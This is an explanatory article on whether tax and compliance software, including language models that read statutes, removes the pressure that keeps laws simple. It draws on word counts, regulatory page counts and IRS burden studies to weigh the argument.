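# Does machine-readable compliance let rules become too complex for people to understand?

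## The argument that software removes the pressure for simple rules

Machine-readable compliance means using software that reads the rules, or a coded version of them, to work out how to meet legal duties. People do this when they file income tax returns with a program such as TurboTax, and banks do it when their computers check each payment against a list of sanctioned names. The software saves a great deal of time, but since at least 2002 writers on taxation have argued that it also removes one of the reasons lawmakers had for keeping rules simple. They argue that complicated rules were a burden when people had to work out their obligations by hand, and that lawmakers heard complaints about that burden until software removed it.

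The argument is about rule complexity, meaning how many parts a body of rules has, how much those parts depend on one another, and how hard the rules are to apply. Its proponents started with the US federal income tax, where ordinary households face complicated law every spring and where home software arrived early. But the same reasoning applies wherever a machine can apply a rule. In the argument's strongest form, the result is bodies of law that no person can follow and nobody knows how to take apart.

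### Three generations of tools

The first compliance programs used hand-coded rules. Congress writes tax law in legal English, so specialists at a software company read each provision and turn it into questions and formulas. The user answers the questions, such as how much student loan interest they paid, and the program runs the formulas in order and fills in the forms. When Congress changes a provision, the specialists rewrite the formula, and the user may see one extra question or none.

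Small companies wrote the first tax preparation programs in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (Zelenak 2010), the fullest legal treatment of the argument. Electronic filing developed alongside them. IEEE Spectrum's *Software Rules Tax Preparation but at What Cost* describes a 1986 pilot in which an employee of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had to switch on a modem manually whenever returns came in. The agency received 25,000 electronic returns that year and 68 million in 2005. *Changes in Tax Preparation Methods, 1993-2003* (Toder 2005) found that the share of individual taxpayers who prepared their returns by hand, with neither software nor a paid preparer, fell from 41 percent to 13 percent between those years. The share who used software themselves rose from under 8 percent to 25 percent, and the share who paid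 a preparer rose from 51 to 62 percent.

Unlike a household, which files taxes once a year, a firm has duties every day, under rules that several authorities keep changing. Firms track these duties with compliance-monitoring systems, which the finance industry calls RegTech. The systems continuously compare a firm's records with a list of its duties. For example, a US bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, so its system adds up each customer's cash deposits over the day, flags any total above that amount, drafts the report and keeps a log for the examiners. Staff still decide what the duties are and enter them into the system, but they no longer look at every transaction.

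*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. It argues that even if cost were no issue, manual work could never keep large and constantly changing AI systems compliant at the necessary speed. If that is right, firms will be able to obey some rules only by using software.

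Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, work directly from the wording of a law. A user supplies the statute and some facts about the business, and the model drafts a list of duties, a risk assessment or a finished report. Nobody has to turn the provision into formulas first, so compliance with even an obscure local ordinance that no software company would have coded can be automated on the day the ordinance appears. O'Keefe and Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), forecast that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. Ohm, in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), expects the cost to fall close to zero and warns that the laws written for such a world could grow "beyond human comprehension."

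Some researchers would give software a smaller role. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), a paper from the Computing Research Association, proposes extracting structure from existing regulations and automating part of the compliance work, while keeping the ordinary-language text as the authoritative source of legal meaning. Anyone who doubts the computer's version could then check it against the text. Much of the argument depends on whether people could still understand that text.

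### A parking tariff, by hand and by app

Suppose a city council charges for parking in the center by street, hour and vehicle size, and drivers pay at a meter. A driver has to find the sign, work out which line applies and count out coins, and a mistake can mean a fine. A rule's felt compliance cost is the time, money and annoyance it causes the person bound by it, counting only what that person notices. If a driver pays an extra twenty cents without noticing, it isn't part of the felt cost, and the driver has no motive to call a councillor.

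Then the council introduces an app. The phone detects where the car is, looks up the tariff and charges a card. The tariff is as long as before, but the driver no longer reads it. This is absorption, in which a tool takes over the work of applying a rule, so the rule stays complex but feels easier to comply with. The council could have spared drivers the same trouble through simplification, by setting one price for the whole city, and drivers would then have had a tariff they could remember.

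Once drivers have stopped reading the tariff, officials can try pricing rules that would not fit on a street sign, such as prices that change every 15 minutes, a residents' discount that shrinks as the car's emissions rise, or a surcharge on match days. If rules become more numerous or intricate because each new one has become easier to obey, that growth is a rebound.

Ten years later, the council has scrapped the meters, and the staff who understood the old tariff have retired. Some residents chose their cars with the discount in mind, and the budget depends on the surcharges. Drivers and councillors may all now prefer a single price, but nobody can say what the change would cost or who would be worse off. This is an example of lock-in, where an institution persists because reversing it has become too expensive or too difficult, whether or not people still want it.

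### Early statements of the argument

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, had published a complete version of this argument by April 2002. Its commentary *Cracking the Tax Code* began by praising the programmers of tax software. It reported that Americans had spent 4.6 billion hours on their federal income tax filings in 2001, and that 57 percent of individual taxpayers had paid a professional to prepare theirs. Programs costing no more than $40 now led people through the rules step by step, it said, and the number of returns that individuals prepared on their own computers and filed electronically had grown by almost 40 percent in a year.

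The commentary then predicted three consequences, each leading to the next. People would resent the income tax less because filing would no longer be painful. Reformers who wanted a flat tax or a value-added tax would therefore find it harder to rouse voters against an incomprehensible code. Lawmakers, with less outrage to fear, would feel freer to add incentives meant to steer citizens' behavior. The commentary called withholding, in which employers deduct tax from each paycheck before the worker sees the money, "a similar anesthetic" and argued that it had encouraged higher tax rates, as software might now encourage greater complexity. The prediction came from an opponent of the income tax itself, who saw public anger as useful to the cause. The mechanism does not depend on that view, and people with quite different politics soon described it too.

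Most of them had the alternative minimum tax, or AMT, in mind. This is a second income tax calculation that allows fewer deductions than the ordinary one. The taxpayer works out both and pays whichever is higher. Doing this by hand is miserable. The tax historian Joseph Thorndike wrote in 2005 that software and professional preparers had made the federal revenue system, and the AMT in particular, "just a bit too painless." *Talking back* (Regnier, 2007) quoted the passage for readers of CNN Money. One of those readers described watching the refund on the screen grow, then shrink once the program had worked out the AMT. "It should be upsetting, but it really isn't," he wrote.

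Thorndike argued more generally in a *New York Times* article the same year that Congress had made taxes steadily more complicated and taxpayers had turned to preparers and software to cope. He said this convenience had then led to inertia, "shielding bad policy from the wrath of taxpayers." He called this a vicious cycle. Toder argued more cautiously the same spring that software lowers the burden at any given level of complexity, and so may weaken whatever limited support exists for simplification.

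Howard Gleckman, a columnist at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, discussed Thorndike's article during the bank bailouts and added the anecdote that people most often associate with the argument. He had once asked a staff member of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax bills, why people would put up with an especially complex measure that the committee had just approved. The staffer smiled and answered, "Turbo Tax." This is a single remark recalled from memory, and it may have been a joke, but it suggests that at least one person close to the drafting of tax law was counting on software to handle the complexity.

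Gleckman also imagined the AMT without tax software. Many people who owed it would not have known, so they would have paid the ordinary tax, received a bill with interest and penalties, and complained to Congress. Others would have known they owed it and tried to complete the form, and he thought the experience would have sent them marching on Washington. He conceded that nobody could prove that software had caused the complexity. His closest evidence was a study of road tolls by the economist Amy Finkelstein. He summarized it as finding that tolls were up to 40 percent higher on roads with electronic collection because drivers there do not know what they are paying. The study is more relevant to how much governments charge when people stop noticing the price than to how complex the charges become.

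Gleckman made a fuller version of the argument in April 2012 in *Tax Day*, a column for the Tax Policy Center that the *Christian Science Monitor* reprinted. His own return was 59 pages long, including worksheets. The official instructions for the AMT form were 12 pages long, and he quoted a passage that is close to unreadable. Yet by the tax agency's estimate, 92 percent of taxpayers had help from software or a preparer in 2009, so hardly anyone had to read the instructions. He wrote that technology spares the taxpayer and, more importantly, "immunizes the politicians from the consequences of their decisions." He jokingly proposed a one-year ban on tax software and paid preparers.

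His colleague Donald Marron did not endorse the ban. In *Should We Blame TurboTax for Tax Code Complexity?* (2012), he compared the idea to other rebound effects, such as people driving more when they have fuel-efficient cars, eating more cookies when they are low-fat, and taking more risks on hikes when they carry cellphones. But the driver who saves on fuel also decides how far to drive, whereas with taxes the household saves the effort and Congress decides whether to add complexity. The argument therefore needs an explanation of how the household's saved effort affects Congress's decision.

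### Five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument consists of five claims.

1. Felt compliance cost restrains lawmakers, because people who struggle with a rule complain about it.
2. Tools remove felt compliance cost.
3. Lawmakers then add complexity that they would otherwise have avoided.
4. Past some point, people can no longer oversee the rules. Oversight here means people's ability to tell what rules do, notice errors, and change the rules knowing what the change will do.
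5. The result is hard to reverse.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. The early writers mostly assumed that complaints restrain legislatures. But Gleckman himself noticed that much of the tax code's complexity exists to cut people's taxes, which complicates this assumption. A parent may tolerate a worksheet to get a tax credit, and lawmakers may gain more votes from the credit than they lose over the worksheet.

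Even if complaints do restrain lawmakers, software might still leave people plenty to complain about, since they would still have to keep receipts. Gleckman later reported, again for the Tax Policy Center, on an Associated Press-GfK poll in which 58 percent of respondents called filling out their tax forms easy and only 7 percent said they did it by hand. He took this as confirmation that software and preparers had made people indifferent to complexity. But he also noted that more than two-thirds of taxpayers take the standard deduction, a flat amount that replaces itemized claims, and that most report only wages. Many of those returns would be fairly easy on paper.

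Even if software has removed the burden of following complex rules, lawmakers need not respond by adding more. They may have other reasons for restraint, or they may add the same rules for reasons unrelated to software. Complexity and the use of tax software could also rise together because complexity leads people to use the software. Toder thought cheaper computers were probably the main cause of the growth in tax software, but that the growing complexity of the tax code also contributed by driving people to seek help.

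More complexity does not automatically defeat oversight. Gleckman had complained about needing to buy software or pay a preparer, and *The Other Price of Tax Complexity* describes his surprise at how many readers did not mind. One asked whether paying a mechanic meant that cars were too complex. The challenge is fair, because people depend on experts for most things and come to little harm. The usual reply is that citizens, unlike car owners, are supposed to judge laws and vote accordingly. The Washington Post's *April 15th* (2005) took that side, holding that "automating returns undermines the common good" and that a tax system ought to make citizens ask hard questions about public spending. Gleckman himself worried that people who cannot follow the code assume that it favors their neighbors.

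Finally, a legislature can repeal a provision with a single vote, even if none of its members understands it. A loss of oversight therefore lasts only if something obstructs that vote, such as dependence on the software, ignorance of what repeal would do, or resistance from people who profit from the present arrangement. Marron's post mentions an allegation of such resistance. Citing securities filings and lobbying records, the journalist Matt Stoller had accused Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, of lobbying against efforts to make it easier for citizens to file taxes without software.

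## What rule complexity is and how much it has grown

People use "complex" to describe at least five different properties of a rule. A rule can be long, contain many separate requirements, or depend on other provisions through cross-references. It can have high computational complexity, which here means that even someone who knows all the facts must do a lot of arithmetic or follow a long sequence of steps to apply it. (Computer scientists use the term differently.) Its meaning can also be uncertain, so that two careful readers with the same facts reach different answers.

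A rule can score high on one of these and low on another. US tax law lets a business deduct its "ordinary and necessary" expenses. The phrase is short and involves no arithmetic, but accountants and courts have argued for generations over which expenses qualify. By contrast, most people who owe the alternative minimum tax could agree on what the form requires but would still need hours to complete it by hand.

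Software handles some of these properties far better than others. A tax program with hand-coded formulas follows cross-references and does arithmetic almost instantly. To claim the deduction for ordinary and necessary expenses, however, the user has to judge which expenses qualify and enter the total. A program can therefore make a long, intricate rule feel easy if the rule is well defined, but it does little for a short, vague one.

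### Why shorter law can be harder to follow

Politicians usually judge complexity by length. Senator Ted Cruz often said that the US tax code has more words than the Bible, and in January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate two regulations for every one they issued. The law professor Emily Cauble argued in *Superficial Proxies for Simplicity in Tax Law* (2018) that a preoccupation with length often makes tax law harder to follow.

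She imagines an income tax form with a single line, where the instructions tell taxpayers to calculate the tax they owe and write it down. The form would be very short, but anyone completing it honestly would have to read the tax code. For the opposite case, she quotes another legal scholar, R. George Wright, who imagined a code with a separate section for every dollar amount of income, each stating the tax due. The code could have millions of sections, but a taxpayer would need only one, and a drafter could turn the whole code into a table.

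Cauble describes several ways that keeping tax law short can make it harder to understand. Congress often saves words by importing language from another section of the code with modifications, so the reader has to find that section and apply the changes mentally. Lawmakers who later amend the borrowed section must check every provision that relies on it. Congress also writes short rules with unintuitive results, such as a taxable gain where the taxpayer made no economic gain, and these trap people who act before looking up the law. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its guidance brief by leaving out exceptions, which can mislead the people those exceptions cover. Sometimes officials issue no guidance at all, leaving taxpayers unsure how the law applies.

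Deleting regulations can do the same damage. Many tax regulations only explain what a statute means. If the Treasury removes one, taxpayers must still follow the statute but have less help understanding it. Cauble accepts that length has some bearing on complexity, and she does not claim to have proved that political talk about word counts causes bad drafting. But her examples show that a change in word count is weak evidence that law has become simpler or more complex.

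### Counting words, duties and cross-references

Researchers use word counts as a rough measure of complexity because they can count words for any country that publishes its laws. The total goes up when a legislature creates a new tax credit, but also when it adds a definition that settles an old dispute. One of the IRS's methods for estimating paperwork time also relied on the number of lines on a form and the number of words in its instructions.

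RegData, a dataset from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, comes closer to counting separate requirements. Its software searches US federal regulations for "shall," "must," "may not," "required" and "prohibited," which usually signal a binding duty, and counts each occurrence as one restriction. The center's *Reducing Administrative Incomprehensibility with Data Tools and Standardization* put the total at 1.08 million restrictions in more than 103 million words. Its reason for having computers do the reading was that "there are simply too many rules for any one person to understand."

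The count gives the same weight to a duty to keep a receipt and a duty to refit a power plant. Twenty tasks listed after a single "must" count once, but they count twenty times if the drafter repeats the word for each task. FRTracker, a newer platform, identifies complete duties instead. Each entry combines an actor such as an employer, a binding verb and an action, as Leahey (2026) explains in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*. This should exclude stray uses of the binding words, but it does not show how much each duty costs.

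*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2020) treats the federal statutes of the United States and Germany as networks of provisions linked by explicit cross-references. An algorithm grouped provisions that refer heavily to one another into clusters, which corresponded to legal topics. The researchers followed these clusters over about 25 years to see how much the law had grown and which topics had grown most. Chicago-Kent, the law school where Katz teaches, reports that US statutes grew from 14 million to 21.2 million words (51 percent) and German statutes from 4.5 million to 7.4 million (64 percent).

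Such a network includes only the connections that drafters wrote down. Two rules can interact without either citing the other, as when a fire rule requires a factory to keep a door unlocked and a security rule requires the factory to lock it. Cauble quotes the legal scholars J.B. Ruhl and Daniel Martin Katz, who write that even if every rule were perfectly clear, people could struggle to comply because obeying one rule can make it harder to obey another. The network also does not show how much work each link creates, since one reference may lead to a one-line definition and another to an entire tax regime.

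Computational complexity and uncertainty are harder to measure. The number of forms and worksheets gives a rough idea of the arithmetic, and the number of court disputes a rough idea of the uncertainty, although people mostly litigate when enough money is at stake. These two properties can also move in the opposite direction from the other properties. For example, a legislature that replaced "ordinary and necessary" with a detailed list would increase the word count, and probably the number of restrictions and cross-references, but make the answer more certain.

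### Tax codes in six countries

*Rising Income Tax Complexity* (Benzarti and Wallossek, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on tax law, combining a survey of taxpayers with word counts.

A July 2023 survey of 796 employed US taxpayers, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, found that 77 percent considered filing tedious. Most of those who filed for themselves thought taxes had become more complicated since they first filed, and the people with the longest experience reported the largest increases. On a slider from simplifying taxes a lot more to complicating them a lot more, 46 percent chose the far end for simplification. Most thought complexity made the system less fair and encouraged evasion. Respondents willing to pay for a simpler system offered an average of $130 a year, and those willing to pay for a return that the government had already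 filled in offered an average of $77.

These answers count against the idea that software has removed the burden people feel in complying with the income tax. About 85 percent of the respondents prepared their own returns. Benzarti and Wallossek found that people who did not use a paid preparer spent an average of 4.4 hours on their returns. They spent half of that time using tax software, 1.4 hours finding paperwork and 0.8 hours studying the rules. So a group that probably relied heavily on software still noticed the complexity and disliked it. Most people in the poll that Gleckman cited called their forms easy, but they may still have found them tedious.

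The survey is weaker evidence that the law itself has changed. The sample was not representative, since taxpayers nationally prepared only 44 percent of returns themselves. People's finances also tend to become more complicated as they buy homes, have children and invest, so someone who first filed in 1990 could find taxes harder today even if Congress had never changed the code.

The word counts avoid that problem. Benzarti and Wallossek counted the words in the Internal Revenue Code, the main US federal tax statute, for each year from 1994 to 2021. It grew from 3.1 million to 4.3 million words, an increase of about 40 percent, or roughly 1.2 percent a year. They also counted tax law in Canada, France, Germany, Morocco and Switzerland. All six codes grew, and other countries had larger relative increases than the United States, though the US code was still the longest. The comparison between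 countries is loose because the records cover different periods. The French texts go back to 1979, while the Moroccan ones start in 2008.

Some of the jumps also depend on where a country puts a rule. The German count rose sharply in 1995, when the legislature added child support rules to the income tax law. The Swiss count fell in 2014, when the legislature removed 19 paragraphs on special assessments. A family benefit lengthens the tax code in a country that pays it through the tax system, and another statute in a country that does not. The researchers therefore compare each country with its own past and put little weight on differences in length between countries.

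Other measures suggest that US tax law has become more complex, not merely longer. Benzarti and Wallossek cite earlier research that found 103 income tax sections in 1954 and 736 in 2005. Another study they cite counted the code's subdivisions and cross-references together, and found that the total rose from under 50,000 in 1991 to almost 70,000 in 2012. The average taxpayer also files more forms than before. But the researchers did not test whether tax software contributed to the increase in complexity.

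### The accumulation of federal regulations

Most US rules are regulations that federal agencies write to supply the details of statutes passed by Congress. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the regulations in force, arranged by subject. Removing a regulation generally requires the same formal procedure as issuing one, so an agency has to spend staff time even to remove a rule that nobody is thinking about. Regulatory accumulation occurs when agencies add rules faster than they remove old ones.

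Official page counts from the Federal Register (2022) show how the Code has grown.

| Year | Pages in the Code of Federal Regulations | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 22,877 | |
| 1970 | 54,834 | +140% |
| 1980 | 102,195 | +86% |
| 1990 | 126,893 | +24% |
| 2000 | 138,049 | +9% |
| 2010 | 165,491 | +20% |
| 2020 | 186,069 | +12% |

The totals before 1970 include supplements, so the increase for the 1960s is approximate. By the end of 2023 the Code had passed 190,000 pages. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) reports that the number of restrictions in RegData rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024, and calculates an average growth rate of 1.9 percent a year.

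The timing of the Code's growth fits poorly with the idea that software caused it. The Code more than quadrupled in length between 1960 and 1980, before most firms had a computer that could help them comply with it. Growth was much slower in the decades when such computers became common. It rose from 9 percent in the 1990s to 20 percent in the 2000s, possibly a modest rebound, but fell to 12 percent in the 2010s and never came near the pace of the 1960s and 1970s. Still, page counts cannot rule out that growth would have stopped altogether without software.

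A change in the length of individual rules fits the argument better. *Numbers of rules and page counts in the Federal Register*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, reports that agencies issued an average of 4,596 final rules a year in the 1990s and 3,248 in 2024. Yet the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of new and proposed rules, had more pages in 2024 than in any earlier year. Agencies seem to be writing fewer and longer rules, as one would expect if complex rules had become easier to handle. However, the journal also prints notices, corrections and presidential documents, so its page count is only a rough guide to the length of the rules.

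### What the deregulation drive removed

Early in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove ten regulations for every new one. The White House office that reviews regulations later reported 646 deregulatory actions, five significant new regulations, and savings of $211.8 billion in the first eight months.

*Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, found that only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The other 428 concerned guidance documents, policy letters and internal material. Most of the 218 removed text that no longer had any effect, such as tobacco rules for programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. Deleting such text spares readers some confusion but does not remove any of their legal duties.

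RegData's co-creator Patrick McLaughlin found in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (2026) that the Code lost 611,419 words (0.57 percent) and 9,751 restrictions (0.87 percent) in the first year. If restrictions went back to growing at their long-run average of 1.9 percent a year, agencies would replace the lost ones in about six months. He and Dariel Rozinsky also audited 2,334 final rules and classed 481 as deregulatory. Of those, 162 were repeals and 128 only delayed a requirement.

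The drive had a larger effect on the amount of new material. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* (2026) counted 107,262 Federal Register pages in 2024 and 61,584 in 2025. Part of that drop is normal, because presidents hurry to finish rules in their last year and new administrations start slowly. The pace in 2026 was similar to the year before, with 862 final rules in the first four months compared with 2,441 in all of 2025, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deregulation by the numbers* (2026). In July the administration announced a plan that targets 702 more rules for cuts, according to Revell's Fox Business article *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save* (2026).

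Political pressure against regulation persists even with compliance software in use. It can slow the addition of new rules, but it has so far done little to shrink the existing body of rules.

### The estimated cost to economic growth

Critics of regulatory accumulation often cite an estimate by Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020), in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*. In their model, economic growth comes from firms' investment in innovation. The three economists used it to derive equations relating regulation to each industry's performance, then fitted them to data on 22 US industries from 1977 to 2012, with RegData as the measure of how much regulation applied to each industry. They calculated that if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, the economy would have grown by an extra 0.8 percentage points a year and been about 25 percent larger in 2012.

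Their explanation is that regulation distorts the investments that lead to innovation. According to a summary of the paper by Bruegel, a Brussels research group, accumulation makes this worse because it leaves firms with duplicate, obsolete and even contradictory rules. A rule that looks harmless by itself can be costly when added to a thousand others. The 2026 White House report uses the estimate in its case for deregulation.

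One objection to this result is that it relies on restriction counts, which treat a trivial duty and an expensive one as equal. Another is that it relies on a correlation between regulation and economic performance, which could arise because regulators often respond to trouble. If banks collapse and Congress then orders new banking rules, slow growth and heavy regulation will appear together in the data even if the rules did no harm.

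A later Mercatus study, *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, tried to isolate the effect of regulation by comparing US states of different ages, on the theory that interest groups in older states have had longer to obtain restrictions. It estimated that 10 percent more restrictions reduce a typical state's annual growth by about one-seventh. This method works only if a state's age does not affect growth in some other way. Older states may also have older industries and infrastructure, and in that case the estimate would mix their effects with those of regulation.

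The scenario is hard to check because nobody has observed an economy with the technology of 2012 and the regulations of 1980. Gross domestic product also leaves out much of what regulation is meant to achieve, including most of the benefit of preventing deaths from pollution, so even a correct estimate of lost growth would not show that the rules did more harm than good. Clyde Wayne Crews, who has criticized federal regulation for decades, writes in *Why we need a regulatory budget* (2026) that "there is no agreement on the costs and benefits of regulation" and that there never will be. Accumulation probably slows growth to some extent, but the estimate of 0.8 points a year comes from a single model.

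Compliance software can do little to reduce this kind of cost, whatever its size. Software reduces the work of finding out what a rule requires and proving that the firm has done it. If a rule stops a company from building a plant, filling in the application faster doesn't get the plant built. Firms would still have reasons to lobby against regulations even if the paperwork cost them nothing. The paperwork also still takes a lot of time. Crews reports that the government's own tally was 11.7 billion hours a year in January 2026.

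### More rules for a larger society

A rulebook may grow because lawmakers have lost their restraint or because there is more to regulate. Katz and colleagues began with the hypothesis that a more diverse and interconnected society produces more diverse and interconnected rules. Their main finding, as Computational Legal Studies summarizes it, was that most of the growth in American and German law came from the expansion of the welfare state, backed by an expansion of the tax state. A country that pays for health care or supports families needs rules about who qualifies, how much they receive and who pays. Voters may want the program and accept the rules that come with it. This explanation does not depend on software, although it does not rule out software as an additional cause.

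The Code of Federal Regulations had fewer pages per dollar of real output in 2012 than in 1980. It grew by about 1.7 percent a year over that period, while the economy, according to the White House report, grew by just under 2.8 percent a year in real terms. Anyone who claims that lawmakers have become less restrained has to explain why the rules should have grown even more slowly than they did.

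The comparison is less reassuring about oversight, because economic growth can pay for more lawyers, inspectors and software but doesn't help any one person read faster. A legislator who wanted to read the whole Code in 2012 would have had to read 174,557 pages, about 70 percent more than in 1980.

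## How software lowers the cost of obeying a complicated rule

A taxpayer can comply with the tax code without reading it, and tax software lets them comply without even knowing which parts apply. If a user answers that they earned no money abroad, the program never shows them the rules on foreign income.

Marcuss, Contos and colleagues (2013), most of whom worked in the IRS's research office, use the same rules as an example in *Income Taxes and Compliance Costs*. They point out that someone who has never worked abroad may still have to find out what "foreign earned income" is, just to rule it out. Much of the tax code is irrelevant to any one household, so a large part of preparing a return by hand is ruling things out, which software does well. Software also supplies the current version of each form and does the arithmetic. It can also help with planning, for example by showing how much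 tax a larger pension contribution would save.

### What software leaves to the user

The user still has to supply most of the facts the program needs. A hairdresser who drives to her clients' homes and wants to deduct the mileage has to write down each trip when she makes it. If she has no log when she opens the program the following April, it can't calculate the deduction. Software can also help with planning, such as by comparing selling shares in December with selling them in January, but only if the user thinks to ask before the year ends.

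*The Effects of Tax Software and Paid Preparers on Compliance Costs* (Guyton, Korobow and colleagues, 2005) concluded that preparing a return on a computer cannot eliminate record-keeping, gathering documents or tax planning. Paying a professional doesn't eliminate them either. In the survey by Benzarti and Wallossek, people who used a preparer still spent almost two hours looking for paperwork and more than half an hour reading about the rules, plus an hour traveling to the preparer and waiting.

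According to the IRS's *Supporting Statement* for tax year 2025, the average individual filer spends 12 hours on a return. Record-keeping takes five of those hours, planning two, completing and submitting the forms four, and everything else one. Even if software completed and submitted the forms instantly, eight hours would remain.

Marcuss and colleagues divided the cost of filing among the parts of the tax law that cause it. Reporting income accounted for over half, deductions for about a quarter, and credits for 14 percent. The alternative minimum tax, which critics often cite as an example of painful complexity, accounted for 1.6 percent, though it may still have been a heavy burden for the few people who owed it. Most of the cost came from more ordinary parts of the law, and much of it from tracking and proving income, where software helps least.

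### What an extra line costs

The same study provides the best estimate of how much software changes the cost of complexity. The IRS asked taxpayers how much time and money they spent on their 2010 returns. It sampled at random from 15 groups, one for each combination of three ways of preparing a return and five levels of complexity. Of the people it could reach, 42 percent responded. They spent an average of 12.5 hours and $198. The researchers valued each person's hours at roughly their after-tax wage and added the money spent, for an average total burden of $373.

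They then fitted a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of the burden depends on characteristics of the taxpayer and the return, including income, the kinds of items reported, the preparation method, and the logarithm of the number of lines. Because burden and lines are both in logarithms, the coefficient on lines works like an exponent. If the coefficient is 0.399, doubling the lines while everything else stays the same multiplies the burden by 2 to the power 0.399, or about 1.32.

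| Preparation method | Coefficient on log of line count | Extra burden when lines double | Fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.399 | 32% | none (baseline) |
| Software | 0.192 | 14% | 1.180 |
| Paid preparer | 0.235 | 18% | 2.708 |

The fixed terms are positive because using software or a preparer involves some burden however simple the return is. A software user has to buy the program, install it and learn how it works, so a very short return is less burdensome to complete by hand. In the model, the two methods are equally burdensome at about 300 lines, if the returns are otherwise identical. Around that point, an extra line adds about half as much burden for a software user as for someone working by hand.

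When lawmakers add a provision, they add only the burden of the extra lines, because the user has already bought and learned the program. If the estimates are right, software roughly halves the burden that a longer return adds. That is a large reduction, but far from the painless filing that some early critics described.

### Taxpayers choose their own method

The people who chose each method differ in ways the model does not account for. Someone with three jobs and a box of loose receipts may buy software because their return is already complicated, while someone who enjoys paperwork may stay with paper. So the coefficients don't show what would happen if the same person switched methods.

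Guyton and colleagues estimated that taxpayers who used software would have needed 7.5 more hours to do their taxes by hand and would have saved only $11. They used IRS surveys covering 1999 and 2000, in which software users spent an average of 37.3 hours on their taxes and those who worked by hand spent 17. Comparing these averages directly is misleading because the two groups differed. To adjust for the differences, the researchers estimated how likely each taxpayer was to choose each method and used those probabilities in their model. A model without this correction implied that software users could save almost 10 hours by going back to paper.

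The correction had the opposite effect for people who worked by hand. Switching to software would have added about 17 hours to their work. The researchers found this plausible for people who did not own a computer, or whose returns were too simple to justify learning a program. Each group seemed to be using a method that suited it.

The corrected figures imply that software reduced its users' time by about 17 percent. Programs have improved a lot since 2000, so the saving is probably larger today. Marcuss and colleagues did not correct their line-count estimates in this way, so the gap between their figures of 32 and 14 percent could be too large or too small.

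Contos, Guyton and colleagues (2010), in *Individual Taxpayer Compliance Burden*, reported that the number of subsections and cross-references in the tax code rose by about 30 percent between 2000 and 2007. They estimated that the average inflation-adjusted cost of compliance did not rise over the same period and may have fallen. Their leading explanations were the spread of software and paid preparers and a general rise in productivity. They concluded that technology was offsetting the growing complexity, "at least for now."

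But much of the new law may not have applied to the average household. Only about 8 percent of taxpayers moved from the low complexity category into a higher one during those years. If Congress wrote most of the new subsections for businesses and investors, the average burden could have stayed flat with little help from software.

### Why people moved to software

Marcuss and colleagues found "only limited support" for the law's growing complexity as a primary reason people bought tax software. They looked at people with basic returns, who reported little more than wages, interest or unemployment benefits. Many of them used software or a preparer if they were due a refund, probably because electronic returns produce refunds faster. Those not due a refund were also increasingly getting help. Free online programs had appeared, more people were comfortable with computers, and a program could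 reassure them that the sums were right and no form was missing.

Complexity played some part in the spread of software. Guyton and colleagues found that taxpayers with more complicated returns were more likely to choose software or a preparer, and that people who owned a home computer or had more education were more likely to choose software over a preparer. The growth in software use is therefore a poor measure of how painful the tax code had become. Software would probably have spread even if Congress had left the code alone, and lawmakers would then have faced a public less exposed to complexity.

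### The burden in 2025 and 2026

The IRS received only 6.5 percent of individual returns on paper in 2024, so few people can still be preparing theirs by hand. Yet filing remains a substantial chore. The figures for returns filed in 2025 come from a Federal Register notice (2024) and from *Average American Spends 13 Hours and $290 to File Taxes*, by the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a research group that favors lower and simpler taxes. The 2026 figures come from the IRS and from *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code* (Brady, 2026).

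| | Returns filed in 2025 | Returns filed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per individual return | 13 hours | 12 hours |
| Average out-of-pocket cost | $290 | $290 |
| Total time, individual returns | 2.13 billion hours | 1.95 billion hours |
| Total out-of-pocket cost, individual returns | $48.7 billion | $49.8 billion |
| Total time, all federal taxes | 7.07 billion hours | 6.93 billion hours |

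The drop in estimated hours for individuals does not necessarily mean that filing got easier in 2026. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Individual Income Tax Compliance Burdens Ease for the New Filing Season* attributes the drop mainly to updated modeling and to changes in filing behavior that the IRS found in its surveys. The IRS's breakdown supports this. New survey data and a revised model removed 113 million hours from the estimate, and updated tax return data and related revisions removed another 102 million. New legislation and reporting rules added 32 million.

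Most of those 32 million hours came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 law that created tax breaks for tips, overtime pay and car loan interest, among many other changes. The IRS estimated its net effect at 25.9 million hours and $761 million in expenses, or about nine minutes and $4.50 for each of the 170 million filers. People who claim the new tax breaks will spend more time, but they get a tax cut in return. An average of nine minutes a year is unlikely to stop lawmakers from complicating the tax code if taxpayers' complaints about paperwork are all that holds them back.

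Over a longer period, the average time and real expense of filing have barely changed. The 2010 survey put them at 12.5 hours and $198, and inflation accounts for nearly all of the rise to $290. The IRS has revised its methods since then, so the comparison is rough. Still, the tax code kept getting longer over those years, and software seems to have spared filers the extra work that new provisions would have required without much reducing the work they already had.

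The IRS counts time and money in these estimates but excludes "psychological costs," according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2025). An hour spent worrying about an audit adds nothing to the total, although that kind of worry might lead someone to write to Congress.

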